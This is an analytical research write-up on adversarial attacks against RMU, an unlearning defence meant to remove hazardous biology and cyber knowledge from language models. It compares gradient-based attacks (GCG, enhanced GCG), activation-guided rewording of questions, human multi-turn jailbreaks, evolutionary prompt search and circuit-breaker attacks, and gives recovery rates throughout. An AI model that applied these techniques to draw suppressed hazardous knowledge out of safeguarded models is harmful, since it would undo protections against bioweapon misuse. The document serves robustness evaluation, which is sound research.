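An informal conversation with the RMU model suggests that the opening of a reply is a particularly bad place to check whether an attack has worked. Łucki and colleagues asked the model a harmless question about how to protect oneself from bacteria. The reply began with sensible advice about washing hands, then broke down into misspellings, nonsensical phrases and finally repetition. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which each suspicious word adds noise that spoils the words after it. The attack's target string covers only the first few words, where the noise has done the least damage.

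Łucki and colleagues conclude from the prefilling test that a straightforward use of GCG is "doomed to fail". That is slightly too strong, because they prefilled the answer without an adversarial string in the prompt, whereas a string found by GCG would still be there while the model continued. If a string made the target likelier by suppressing the noise, the rest of the answer might be good as well. But the loss doesn't favor such a string over one that makes the model parrot the target amid the noise, and Thompson and Sklar's experience suggests that a search easily finds the parroting kind. They were attacking refusals, but the biology reply in the original test of RMU looks much the same, since it opened with the target's first words and then broke down.

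Łucki and colleagues describe the test as part of their early exploration of RMU and report neither the number of questions nor a success rate. The test also doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. If objective mismatch were the only problem, GCG could still lower its loss, even though the attack would fail, but in the plot from Dang's thesis the loss did not fall at all. Something else must have stopped that run, whether a flat loss, a weak search or the lack of any useful string in the position it was searching.

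### Fluent answers and correct answers

Like the target string, coherence is a poor measure of whether an attack has worked, even though gibberish is the visible symptom of RMU. Łucki and colleagues found it relatively easy to optimise a prefix that made the RMU model give fluent and plausible answers to WMDP questions, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

To examine this, they put each of 24 prefixes of varying strength before the WMDP questions and let the RMU model write 50 tokens. They then used the original model to compute the text's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability and high when the text is garbled. Without any prefix, the average perplexity was 70. Among prefixes that scored below 40% on WMDP, those that produced more fluent text also tended to produce more correct answers. This relation did not hold above 40%, and the most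 accurate prefixes did not produce the most fluent text. The prefixes with the lowest perplexity ranged widely in accuracy.

Fluency is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge an attack has recovered. An evaluator who counts fluent replies as successful jailbreaks will overestimate the recovery. Łucki and colleagues make this criticism of keyword matching and automated judges, both of which can give credit to a reply that only looks like an answer. Dismissing garbled replies will underestimate the recovery, because a model that picks the correct multiple-choice option may still be unable to write a legible sentence.

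The 53.9% score therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could hold a useful conversation with the model. Li and colleagues judged their original GCG test by reading free-text replies, and some of the most accurate prefixes might have counted as failures by that standard. The two tests also used different models, Zephyr-7B for enhanced GCG and Yi-34B for the original, and the main results table in Łucki and colleagues has no row for standard GCG. The two results are compatible, but they don't directly measure how much better the new attack is.

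A prefix might produce fluent errors by changing how both models process the question. The loss rewards agreement between the RMU model and the original on the same text, so a prefix that obscures a dangerous word for both models can lower the loss while leaving neither able to answer. Running the 24 prefixes on the original model would test this. If its accuracy fell along with the fluency-to-accuracy ratio, the prefixes would be the cause, and we could infer little from the missing answers about what RMU had removed.

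### Masked gradients or the wrong objective

Gradient masking, by definition, requires an input that brings the knowledge out, and none had been available until Enhanced GCG found one. But it found that input using gradients from the RMU model, which counts against the view that RMU has no useful gradients.

The result can still be read as evidence of masking. Attackers have often beaten masked defences by getting a usable signal from somewhere other than the defended model. Athalye and colleagues did this to thermometer encoding, a defence that turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, which no gradient can pass through. An attack designed for those discrete values left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0% when they computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. They used a similar substitution on PixelDefend, which cleans up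 an image with a generative model before classifying it and whose gradients vanish over that long computation. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy, and the attack reduced it to 9%. Enhanced GCG takes its signal from the unprotected Zephyr-7B, so that signal could likewise be replacing a broken gradient.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the two attacks borrow different things. Athalye and colleagues kept the attacker's loss and replaced the derivatives. Łucki and colleagues replaced the loss, and the derivatives still have to pass through RMU's own altered layers. For a token x in the prefix, the gradient of the new loss at one later token is

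∂D/∂x = 2(h − h₀) · (∂h/∂x − ∂h₀/∂x)

The difference h − h₀ is large when the noise is present. The term ∂h/∂x is how fast the RMU model's activations change with the prefix, and the derivation by Dang and colleagues requires it to be zero. The term ∂h₀/∂x is the same quantity for the original model, and it drops out if the software treats the reference activations as fixed numbers at each step. If it stays in, it mainly favours strings that move the original model's activations towards the noise, which does not help recover knowledge. So if the RMU model's activations had been constant for every prefix the search tried, the original model could not have supplied the missing guidance.

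Gradients could still be masked in the later layers. The loss on a target string depends on the final output, so its gradient has to pass back through all of these layers, and Dang and colleagues found that the layer directly after the noise damps small differences. Enhanced GCG avoids these layers by measuring its main loss before them. The same model might therefore mask gradients for an attack that relies on the target string but not for one that matches activations.

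The attack's use of gradients also does not prove that they made it succeed, since GCG's forward passes can find good replacements without them if enough exist. The optimiser from *FLRT* also takes some candidates from the model's predictions of likely tokens. Łucki and colleagues did not repeat the attack with a randomly drawn shortlist of candidates, which would have shown how much the gradients contributed.

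The changes from standard GCG address different explanations of the original failure:

| Change | What it could have repaired |
|---|---|
| Matching activations over the question and answer | An objective that did not track success |
| Measuring the distance in the layers RMU trained | Gradients masked by the later layers |
| Placing the string before the question | A position in which no string could work |
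| Starting from a string found on an easier question | A weak search, or a start deep inside a flat region |
| Allowing insertions and deletions as well as replacements | A weak search |

Łucki and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) say in their introduction that GCG can recover substantial accuracy "after small changes in the loss function", but their experiments don't isolate the effect of those changes. They report only one comparison between versions of the attack, saying without figures that recomputing the reference activations worked better than keeping them fixed. They also warn that noise can make the results of standard GCG tests look misleadingly good, which would be true whether the noise spoils the gradient or makes the target string irrelevant.

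The DPO model for biology is a rough control. It refuses and has no injected noise, so there is no particular reason to expect its gradients to vanish. The attack recovered 58% of the biology score this model had lost and 70% of what RMU had lost. If RMU's gradients had been much less useful under the new loss, the attack would probably have recovered less from RMU than from the DPO model. The comparison shows no sign of masking, though the adjustments made for RMU and the general damage to the DPO model make it less clear.

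On this evidence, objective mismatch is a better-supported explanation than gradient masking. The prefilling test shows that the old objective was inadequate even when fully achieved, and this result doesn't depend on the other changes in enhanced GCG. The evidence for masking is a loss that did not fall in one plotted run, which a string in the wrong position would explain equally well.

Four runs on the same RMU model, all scored by WMDP accuracy, would largely separate these causes. Two would optimise for the target string and two for the activation distance, with the added string before the question in one run of each pair and after it in the other. The optimiser and the starting string would be the same in all four. If the target string failed in both positions while its loss fell, the problem would be the objective. If its loss stayed flat in both positions and the activation distance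 succeeded with the added string before the question, masking by the later layers would be a serious candidate. A gradient-free search on the target string could then test whether its loss can be lowered at all.

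## Attacks that do not use gradients

An attacker who has the weights can always ignore the gradients and use a gradient-free search, so access to gradients should never make an attack worse. If a gradient-free search finds a working input where a gradient attack using the same amount of compute finds none, the gradients must have been uninformative or misleading. This is a stronger sign of masking than a flat loss because it also supplies the working input that the definition of masking requires.

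Comparing a gradient-free attack with a gradient-based one is only fair if both can choose from the same inputs. A search that can rewrite the whole question may succeed where no added string could, even one found with good gradients. The attacks should also have similar budgets, because thousands of attempts sometimes succeed by luck. Both need the same measure of success. Even then, a gradient-free search may succeed more often because it follows a better objective.

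*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that unlearned models resist enhanced GCG better than they resist attacks that change the weights. It suggests, based on the derivation by Dang and colleagues, that the attacker probably receives uninformative gradients. A gradient-free search with the same objective, budget and choice of inputs as enhanced GCG would test this explanation directly.

### Altering the text of the question

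The early layers of a language model mostly encode surface features of the text, and RMU changes only early layers. Łucki and colleagues therefore suspected that RMU's noise depends more on the form of particular words than on the meaning of a question. They first tried 13 kinds of character-level change to WMDP questions, at six densities, without feedback from the model. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B seemed to discuss hazardous subjects more readily, but its biology score hardly changed.

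They then used the model's activations to decide where to make the changes. At the last layer RMU trained, they compared each token's activations with the direction that separates the RMU model from the original. A high cosine similarity indicates that a token carries the noise, so the search altered the text to bring every token's similarity below a chosen threshold. The search needed only forward passes. At one threshold, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original on the same altered questions, while the gap on the unaltered questions was 34.5 points.

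The RMU model may have regained less of its lost score than the 2.2-point gap suggests. The original model was also tested on the altered text, and any drop in its score would narrow the gap. Łucki and colleagues chose the changes that disturbed the original model least, but some damage is likely.

A separate measurement suggests that much of the gain was real. The original model generated continuations of the WMDP questions, and the RMU model's perplexity on them measured how improbable they were under that model. With unaltered questions, the RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the original's. With altered questions, it was only about 16 times as high. Perplexity fell from 2,373 to 22 at a moderate threshold but only to 73 at the strictest, probably because heavier alteration removes more noise but also makes the question harder to read.

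A simple calculation suggests why guided changes worked so much better than blind ones. Suppose a question contains five words, each of which is enough to trigger the noise, and a random alteration has a one in ten chance of stopping any one of them from doing so. The chance of stopping all five at once is one in 100,000. An attacker who sees only the final answer notices no improvement until the last trigger is gone, but one who can see in the activations when each word stops producing noise can remove the triggers one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts on average. Altering every word heavily doesn't solve the problem, because it also garbles the rest of the question.

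Standard GCG would face the same flat loss. The guided search avoids it by measuring something else, but so does enhanced GCG, which still uses gradients. The guided search could also alter the hazardous words themselves, differently for every question, whereas enhanced GCG had to find one prefix for the whole benchmark. The guided search's success therefore doesn't show that gradients were the obstacle.

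This attack is also not black-box, because the attacker has to read the RMU model's activations and, to compute the direction, those of the original model. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot could not run the search, but could reuse altered questions that someone else had found.

### Transfer to other models

Łucki and colleagues tested such reuse on an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model not used in the search. They report that the altered questions improved its accuracy by "up to 29%", but don't say whether this means percentage points or a percentage of the starting score. If the starting score were 30%, accuracy would rise to 59% under the first reading and about 39% under the second.

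A gain of either size suggests that the two RMU models react to some of the same words. The altered questions also drew more knowledge out of the NPO and DPO models, which have no injected noise, so part of the effect may not come from RMU. Papernot and colleagues detected masking by comparing a substitute's gradients with the target's own, but there was no gradient attack on the Mixtral model, so the result supplies only half of that comparison.

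Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, attacked a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with NPO. They used gradients from either the unlearned model or the original to find strings that made the forgotten answers more likely, then tested both sets of strings on the unlearned model. The strings found on the original worked almost as well as those found on the unlearned model, and slightly better when the attacker had to prepare without the test questions. The unlearned model's gradients thus seem to have been about as useful as the original's, so there is little sign of masking in NPO.

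The same test would be harder to interpret for RMU. The original model produces no noise, so optimising a string on it would not select for suppressing noise, and a failed transfer would not be evidence about gradients. A second RMU model would produce noise, but its gradients might be as flat as the target model's.

### People against automated attacks

Human red teamers have bypassed RMU without using gradients. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and turned 43 WMDP biology questions into open-ended ones. The red teamers had only a chat window, with no access to weights or output probabilities. They succeeded 39.6 percentage points more often than the best of six automated attacks. They also beat all six combined by 25.6 points, even though a question counted as broken by the combined attacks if any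 one of them broke it.

Of the successful human attacks, 85.7% took more than one turn of conversation. The overall success rate was lower than in any of the paper's other human tests, the lowest of which was 51.7%. The only count that fits these published figures is 21 successes out of 43, of which 18 took several turns. That means the best automated attack broke four questions, and the six automated attacks together broke ten.

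Gradient masking cannot fully explain the gap between people and the automated attacks. It could have hindered GCG but not people, because GCG uses gradients and people do not. But four of the six automated attacks did not use gradients either, and each of them broke at most four questions, so something other than masking must have limited them.

The number of turns is a more likely reason. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while the red teamers could build on earlier replies. By the reconstructed counts, only three human successes took a single turn, one fewer than the best automated attack had. The red teamers had no reason to limit themselves to one message, so they might have had more single-turn successes if the rules had required it. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people find better single messages than the automated attacks do.

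The budgets and procedures also differed. The red teamers spent 240 hours in total, about five and a half hours per question. They could choose which questions to work on and vary how randomly the model sampled its replies, while the automated attacks ran with default settings. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The experiment does show that someone can recover answers from an RMU model without access to the weights, the setting RMU was designed for. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, so they are unlikely to have supplied many of the answers themselves. They reported that particular words, even in harmless questions, made the model produce gibberish, and that it was harder to attack than other models they had worked on.

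A black-box attacker can also use gibberish as a signal, because it reveals when the noise has started. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that a program can exploit a comparable signal. With text-only access to an unlearned model, the program uses the strength of the model's refusals to work out which questions the model was trained to forget. It recovers the questions but not the answers.

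Comparing human attackers with an automated attack that also uses several turns would be fairer. Li, Han and colleagues left out one such attack, Crescendo, because its code was not yet available. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) later used Crescendo together with dialogue injection.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attack keeps the most promising prompts, varies them and tests the variants. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write the variants and another to score how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals. The search has access only to the unlearned model's replies and can try up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds.

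They tested RMU on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using a Llama model with one billion parameters and 400 questions.

| Attack on the RMU model | Questions with a leaked answer | Approximate number out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 0.25% | 1 |
| 100 independent replies | 0.75% | 3 |
| 1,000 independent replies | 1.75% | 7 |
| Evolutionary search | 16.5% | 66 |

The evolutionary search made about four times as many attempts as the largest run of independent replies. Going from 100 replies to 1,000 added only one percentage point, so the extra attempts probably don't explain the difference, and adapting the prompts evidently helped.

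Rybak and colleagues did not include a gradient attack, so it is unknown whether gradients would have helped more. Their comparison with other unlearning methods is weak evidence that RMU's robustness does not come mainly from bad gradients. If it did, RMU should be comparatively fragile against an attack that needs no gradients, but it had the second-lowest leakage of seven methods. Only gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set leaked less, at 8.25%, while NPO leaked 36.25% and a simplified version of NPO leaked 60%.

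Some of the 66 leaks may also be guesses. The model that writes the prompts is given the correct answer and told not to reveal it, but in the paper's example for RMU, the successful prompt already hints at the answer. A model never trained on the invented authors might get some questions right after enough such hints. Running the same search on such a model would show how many, but the paper reports no such control.

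Luck is a bigger problem in the paper's multiple-choice test, which uses WMDP biology questions but does not include RMU. The search counts as successful if any rewording makes the correct letter the most probable answer. A model that guessed at random each time would choose the correct letter at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. The highest reported success rate, 93% for a model trained to say that it doesn't know, is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

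Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) later reported much higher success rates with a similar attack in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They attacked four kinds of unlearned model, including RMU, on 40 TOFU questions and succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. But they counted a reply as a success if its leakage score exceeded 0.2 out of 1, whereas the judge in *REBEL* rejected replies that scored about 0.8. When they checked ten replies by hand, the automated verdict was right in seven. They also used a larger model and a smaller forget set, so the two studies' estimates of how much RMU leaks aren't comparable.

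### Attacks limited to one message

In the fairest comparison so far, gradient and gradient-free attacks had nearly the same task. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used RMU to unlearn biology from Llama-3-8B and then tried five attacks on the input. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients, and the other three do not. BEAST builds its string from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt. The fifth attack is a prompt written by a person.

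Che and colleagues limited all five attacks to a single turn and scored them by accuracy on WMDP biology. Each attack had to find one input that worked across questions, so that it could not succeed merely by forcing a particular answer, which is the weakness of the multiple-choice test in *REBEL*.

The RMU model scored 26% before the attacks and 34% under the best of the five. No gradient-free attack raised the score by more than eight points, so it is unlikely that any of them beat GCG by a wide margin. Some of the gain may not be recovered knowledge, since the best input attack also raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%. For RepNoise, the best attack added one point.

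Despite these failures, attacks that changed the RMU model's activations or weights raised its score to 57%, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. A single prefix might also work on this model, since enhanced GCG found one for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Unlike enhanced GCG, the standard forms of the five input attacks don't measure the noise in the activations. Together, the two studies suggest that a better objective helps more than avoiding gradients, although they used different base models.

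Fixed rewordings, which involve no search, have done little against RMU either. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with translations, paraphrases, irrelevant added text and several other changes. None significantly improved RMU's biology score. RepNoise also resisted them, though it had lost some general ability. The same set of changes raised the score of a model unlearned with another method, ELM, from about 30% to 57.3%, so these rewordings can expose hidden knowledge.

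These attacks are still a weak test of RMU. Łucki and colleagues had also tried paraphrases and translations, which failed on the same model that guided alterations later broke. Jang and colleagues found that only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a readable answer letter, but about 40% of those letters were correct. This is well above guessing and suggests that the noise is weaker on some questions, although those questions may have been easier.

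### Masking or a wider choice of inputs

The experiments differ mainly in what the attacker could do, so their success rates cannot be used to rank gradient-free attacks against gradient-based ones.

| Attack on RMU | What it could do that standard GCG could not | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guided alterations (Łucki and colleagues) | Change the question's own words and follow the noise in the activations | Better objective and wider choice of inputs |
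| Human red teaming (Li, Han and colleagues) | Hold a conversation over several turns | Wider choice of inputs |
| Evolutionary search (Rybak and colleagues) | Rewrite the whole question with knowledge of the answer | Knowledge probably remains; no evidence about gradients |
| BEAST, PAIR and a human prompt (Che and colleagues) | Little, apart from searching without gradients | No clear sign of masking |

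The guided alterations come closest to supporting masking, because they show that working inputs exist near questions on which the RMU model gives useless answers. To test whether gradients help or hinder the search, a gradient attack would need the same freedom to change the question's words, the same activation signal and the same number of forward passes. Masking would be the natural explanation if this attack did worse than the guided alterations. Otherwise, the original GCG test's failure would be due to its objective and the inputs it was allowed to search.

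## Later tests in which RMU held

With enhanced GCG, a single prefix recovered much of the biology knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. Later attacks on RMU recovered far less, including two that also used enhanced GCG. If these results are correct, gradient masking cannot fully explain RMU's robustness, because some of the failed attacks used no gradients.

### Three attacks on ten models

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP into a harder benchmark, WMDP++. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then attacked each model with enhanced GCG, dialogue injection (which puts an invented conversation before the question) and Crescendo (which leads up to the question over several turns). Each model's result is its highest score under the three attacks.

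Three of the methods are new here or have only been mentioned. ELM trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would, simNPO is a simplified NPO, and OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it conflicts less with the retained data. The biology scores were as follows:

| Model and method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Dialogue injection | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
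| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama, simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, simNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

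Before unlearning, Llama scored 69.1% and Zephyr 65.9%. On Llama, the best attack therefore recovered about 7% of the score that RMU had removed and 79% of what simNPO had removed, although the two unlearned models had similarly low scores without an attack. RMU also held in cybersecurity, where the highest score under attack was 26.6% on Llama and 31.8% on Zephyr.

If masked gradients were RMU's main protection, the two dialogue attacks, which use no gradients, should have done better than enhanced GCG. In biology they did worse. But on Llama they left every method scoring close to 25%, including simNPO, whose knowledge enhanced GCG could reach. The worst case over the three attacks on Llama is therefore in effect the enhanced GCG result. Because the dialogue attacks missed knowledge known to be in simNPO, their failure against RMU on Llama is little evidence about whether its knowledge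 remains. The scoring may partly explain why they failed. Both attacks try to talk a model out of refusing, but Diamant and colleagues take the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a refusal would not have lowered the score.

A separate test added example questions and answers before each WMDP question. Using ordinary biology questions from MMLU as the examples raised ELM's biology score on Zephyr from 26.6% to 55.8%. RMU's score on Zephyr fell from 31.7% to between 24.4% and 28.6%, depending on the examples. Since RMU's noise persists once a trigger word has appeared, biology examples probably start it before the model reaches the question.

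One row of the table raises doubts about the attack. Enhanced GCG lowered simNPO's score on Zephyr from 45.6% to 41.4%, whereas adding no text to the prompt would have left it unchanged. At least one of the searches therefore ended far from the best available input.

### Two scores for one checkpoint

The Zephyr result conflicts with the earlier one. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on the RMU version of Zephyr, but Diamant and colleagues reached 36.4% with an attack built on the same published code.

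| | Łucki and colleagues | Diamant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU model | Public Zephyr checkpoint | The same checkpoint |
| Score without attack | 29.9%, or 31.7% in chat format | 31.7% |
| Score with prefix | 53.9%, or 51.4% in chat format | 36.4% |
| Questions used in the search | 6 | Number not reported |
| Questions used for scoring | All of WMDP biology | All of WMDP biology |
| Starting string | Repeatedly carried over from easier questions | Search in two stages |
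| Penalty for unnatural text | Dropped | Included in the reported settings |
| Prefixes produced | At least 24 | Number not reported |

The prompt format could explain the gap of 17.5 points. The model, the test questions and the scoring rule can't, because they are the same. A chat model normally receives its input in a template that marks whose turn it is, and Łucki and colleagues found prefixes that worked only with the template or only without it. One prefix scored 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it. Searching for a prefix in one format and testing it in the other could therefore have removed most of the gain. Diamant and colleagues used the template for dialogue injection but don't say which format they used for enhanced GCG.

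Selection could also account for the whole gap. Some of the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues analysed scored below 40%, so a group that did only one or two runs could easily have got 36.4%. Diamant and colleagues don't report how many restarts or search steps they used, and they ran all their experiments on a single GPU, so they may have used little compute on each model.

A third possible explanation is the penalty for unnatural text, which steers the search towards strings to which other language models assign high probability. This rules out many of the strings that might suppress the noise. Łucki and colleagues removed the penalty because their test did not need readable prefixes. Neither group ran the attack both with and without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown.

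A generally weak attack is a less convincing explanation. Diamant and colleagues gained 26.4 points against NPO on Zephyr, compared with 16.5 in the earlier study, though the NPO checkpoints differed. The problem seems to have affected RMU more than the other methods. RMU's loss may be flat in most places, so that a search makes progress only from a lucky starting string. Scores would then vary greatly between runs, as they did here. This would be a mild form of gradient masking, but the same variation could come from the prompt format. Testing the original prefix in both formats would take little compute and would rule out one of these causes.

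### Forgotten or broken

No earlier successful attack contradicts the Llama result, but the unlearning that made the model robust also damaged it heavily. To measure the damage, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate 100 safe questions in each subject, meant to be close to the hazardous ones in topic and difficulty. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set. Only language models checked the biology set, and the unaltered Llama answered all 100 of its questions correctly, so they may be easier than intended.

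| Test | Llama, original | Llama, RMU | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 60.1% | 40.2% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| MMLU, school and college biology | 74.7% | 37.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Safe questions near the hazardous topics | 100% | 26% | 98% | 47% |

Guessing would score 25% on all of these. After subtracting that 25%, the Llama model kept 43% of its score on general knowledge, 26% on ordinary biology and almost nothing on questions near the forgotten topics. RMU barely lowered Zephyr's MMLU score, but the model lost about half its score on questions near the forgotten topics.

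The training settings probably explain why Llama suffered more. Diamant and colleagues set α to 5, while Li and colleagues used values between 350 and 1,600. If α has the same meaning in both, the penalty for disturbing harmless text was at least 70 times weaker. By the simple calculation given earlier, the activations for a phrase equally common in both training sets move less than a thousandth of the way to the noise when α is 1,200, but a sixth of the way when α is 5. This larger shift would hurt performance on ordinary questions. It would also make a prefix attack harder, because even a harmless prefix would begin with some noise.

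A larger target vector may have added to the damage. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced a wrong answer option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. This reduced the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr by 19.0% relative to the original model, and accuracy tended to fall further as the target vector grew longer. Methods that work on the model's outputs, such as NPO and DPO, did worse, reducing accuracy by 43.3% on average.

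The Llama model that used RMU to unlearn cybersecurity seems to have lost its general ability to answer questions. It scored 23.0% on MMLU, slightly below guessing, and exactly 26.57% on WMDP cybersecurity with no attack, with dialogue injection and with Crescendo. The simNPO model also scored exactly 26.57% under both dialogue attacks, probably because both models chose the same letter every time. RMU's resistance to attack in this case is not evidence of robustness, since a model that always answers "A" would be just as resistant.

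The result for the biology model is harder to dismiss. SimNPO damaged Llama about as badly, leaving it with 37.1% on MMLU and 29% on the nearby safe questions, yet enhanced GCG brought its score on hazardous questions back to 60.1%. An attack can therefore recover knowledge from a model that scores poorly without one. RMU also doesn't always need to do this much damage to resist prompts. Jang and colleagues tested another RMU version of Llama-3-8B that scored 56.0% on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, and their rewordings never raised its biology score above 28.3%.

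The safe questions could help distinguish forgetting from damage, because the model was not meant to forget their answers. On Zephyr, ELM had reduced the score on them to 28%, but putting similar safe questions before each one raised it to 93%, so the knowledge had been suppressed rather than lost. The same examples lowered RMU's score from 47% to 25%, which could mean that they triggered noise or that the model was really damaged. Diamant and colleagues did not try the prefixes from enhanced GCG on the safe questions. If a prefix restored the score on safe biology questions but left the score on hazardous ones at 25%, the case for selective forgetting would be much stronger.

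### Rewordings that worked on ELM

Jang and colleagues' fixed rewordings failed against RMU, and they found TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, similarly robust. But the TAR model scored only 47.4% on tinyMMLU, and the researchers suspect that its robustness is partly due to general damage to the model.

Placing irrelevant Hindi text before the questions raised ELM's biology score on Zephyr to 57.3%, and it worked on versions of Mistral and Llama too. With the same change, the public RMU version of Zephyr scored 30.1%, compared with 30.7% on the unaltered questions. Its highest score across about 20 variants was 34.2%, with Latin filler. Some of that gain may be luck, since it was the best of many attempts.

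Linear probes could read the correct answer from ELM's activations only when the Hindi text was added. They found nothing useful in RMU's activations with or without it. The prompt evidently never removed RMU's noise, so the experiment could not show whether the model still had the answers.

Jang and colleagues also found that, with one Hindi translation, the RMU model replied with an answer letter to 52% of the questions instead of 37%. If the readable answers had stayed as accurate as before, the overall score would have risen by about two points. It fell slightly, because accuracy on those answers dropped from 39% to 34%. Translation seems to have reduced the number of unreadable replies caused by the noise without recovering knowledge, although Zephyr may just understand Hindi less well than English.

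### Enhanced GCG on detoxified models

RMU also resisted enhanced GCG in a test that involved toxic text rather than hazardous facts. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used unlearning to stop three small models from writing toxic text. Their method, REPO, trains the model until a classifier can't tell the activations on toxic continuations from those on harmless ones. They ran enhanced GCG on the two larger models, and an automated tool rated the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1.

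| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before and after the attack | Gemma-2B, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206, 0.208 | 0.215, 0.217 |
| NPO | 0.230, 0.347 | 0.439, 0.472 |
| DPO | 0.224, 0.660 | 0.244, 0.269 |
| RMU | 0.363, 0.389 | 0.356, 0.358 |

Before unlearning, GPT-2 Medium had a toxicity score of 0.513 and Gemma 0.486. The attack undid about a sixth of RMU's effect on GPT-2 and almost none on Gemma. But it had little effect against any unlearning method on Gemma, so the Gemma results mostly show that the attack was weak. On GPT-2 it made the DPO model much more toxic than the original, so it could do more than restore old behaviour.

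Toxicity is a poor measure of what RMU removed, because gibberish is rarely toxic. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues note that RMU produced largely unintelligible text on toxic prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the perplexity was about 2,080, compared with 18 for the original model. A prefix could therefore weaken the noise considerably without making the output coherent enough to count as toxic. On GPT-2 Medium, removing one direction from the activations at each layer raised the same RMU model's toxicity to 0.525, slightly above the original's, so the model could still produce toxic text that the prefix had failed to elicit.

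### What a failed attack proves

Failed attacks cannot confirm that a model is robust, because a single working input would refute the claim. The 53.9% score on Zephyr therefore stands even if later attempts fall short, unless someone finds an error in the original measurement. The later attempts do suggest that an attacker may need several runs, or more skill, to repeat that score.

A failed attack is still some evidence that no working input exists, and the evidence is stronger if the attack was likely to find one. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a working prefix or not. A failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 9% if the attack finds existing prefixes nine times out of ten, but only to 44% if it finds them one time in five.

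A strong prefix is known to exist for the Zephyr checkpoint, but the search by Diamant and colleagues found nothing close to it in strength. The same procedure's failure on Llama is therefore weak evidence that no prefix works there. Its successes against simNPO and OrthoGrad don't strengthen that evidence, since neither method fills the activations with noise as RMU does. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) raises a similar difficulty. Enhanced GCG succeeded against ordinary NPO but not against versions trained to tolerate small changes to their weights. The paper credits this training with making the model more robust, but success against ordinary NPO cannot show that the attack was strong enough for the altered versions.

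Other kinds of attack give more reason to doubt that RMU erases knowledge. Che and colleagues tested 65 models made with eight unlearning methods, including RMU, and every one scored at least 36% on WMDP biology under the most effective attack. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning an RMU version of Zephyr on retain data raised its cybersecurity score from 27.0% to 42.4%, close to the original model's 44.6%. The knowledge evidently survived in the weights, though perhaps no prompt could elicit it.

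Gradient masking, erasure and general damage all remain possible explanations for the robustness of the RMU version of Llama that Diamant and colleagues trained. Human red teamers recovered answers from a different RMU version of Llama-3-8B, usually over several turns of conversation, so RMU does not always prevent text prompts from extracting the knowledge from this base model.

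## Circuit breakers and attacks on input embeddings

Few groups have attacked the same RMU model with stronger methods, so it is hard to say how much of its resistance would survive them. Researchers have done this kind of retesting on circuit breakers, a defence closely related to RMU. They attacked the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. After they made three small changes to the original attack, the defence stopped none of the harmful requests.

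### A relative of RMU that acts on harmful replies

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended RMU from hazardous subjects to harmful replies of any kind. The training is meant to make the model's activations unusable to its later layers when it begins to write such a reply, so that it can't finish. The training examples are harmful requests with compliant answers. For models that already refuse such requests, the researchers removed the request and kept the answer, which teaches the model to react to what it is writing.

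Their main method, representation rerouting, minimises this loss:

L = a · max(0, cos(h(s), h₀(s))) + b · ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖

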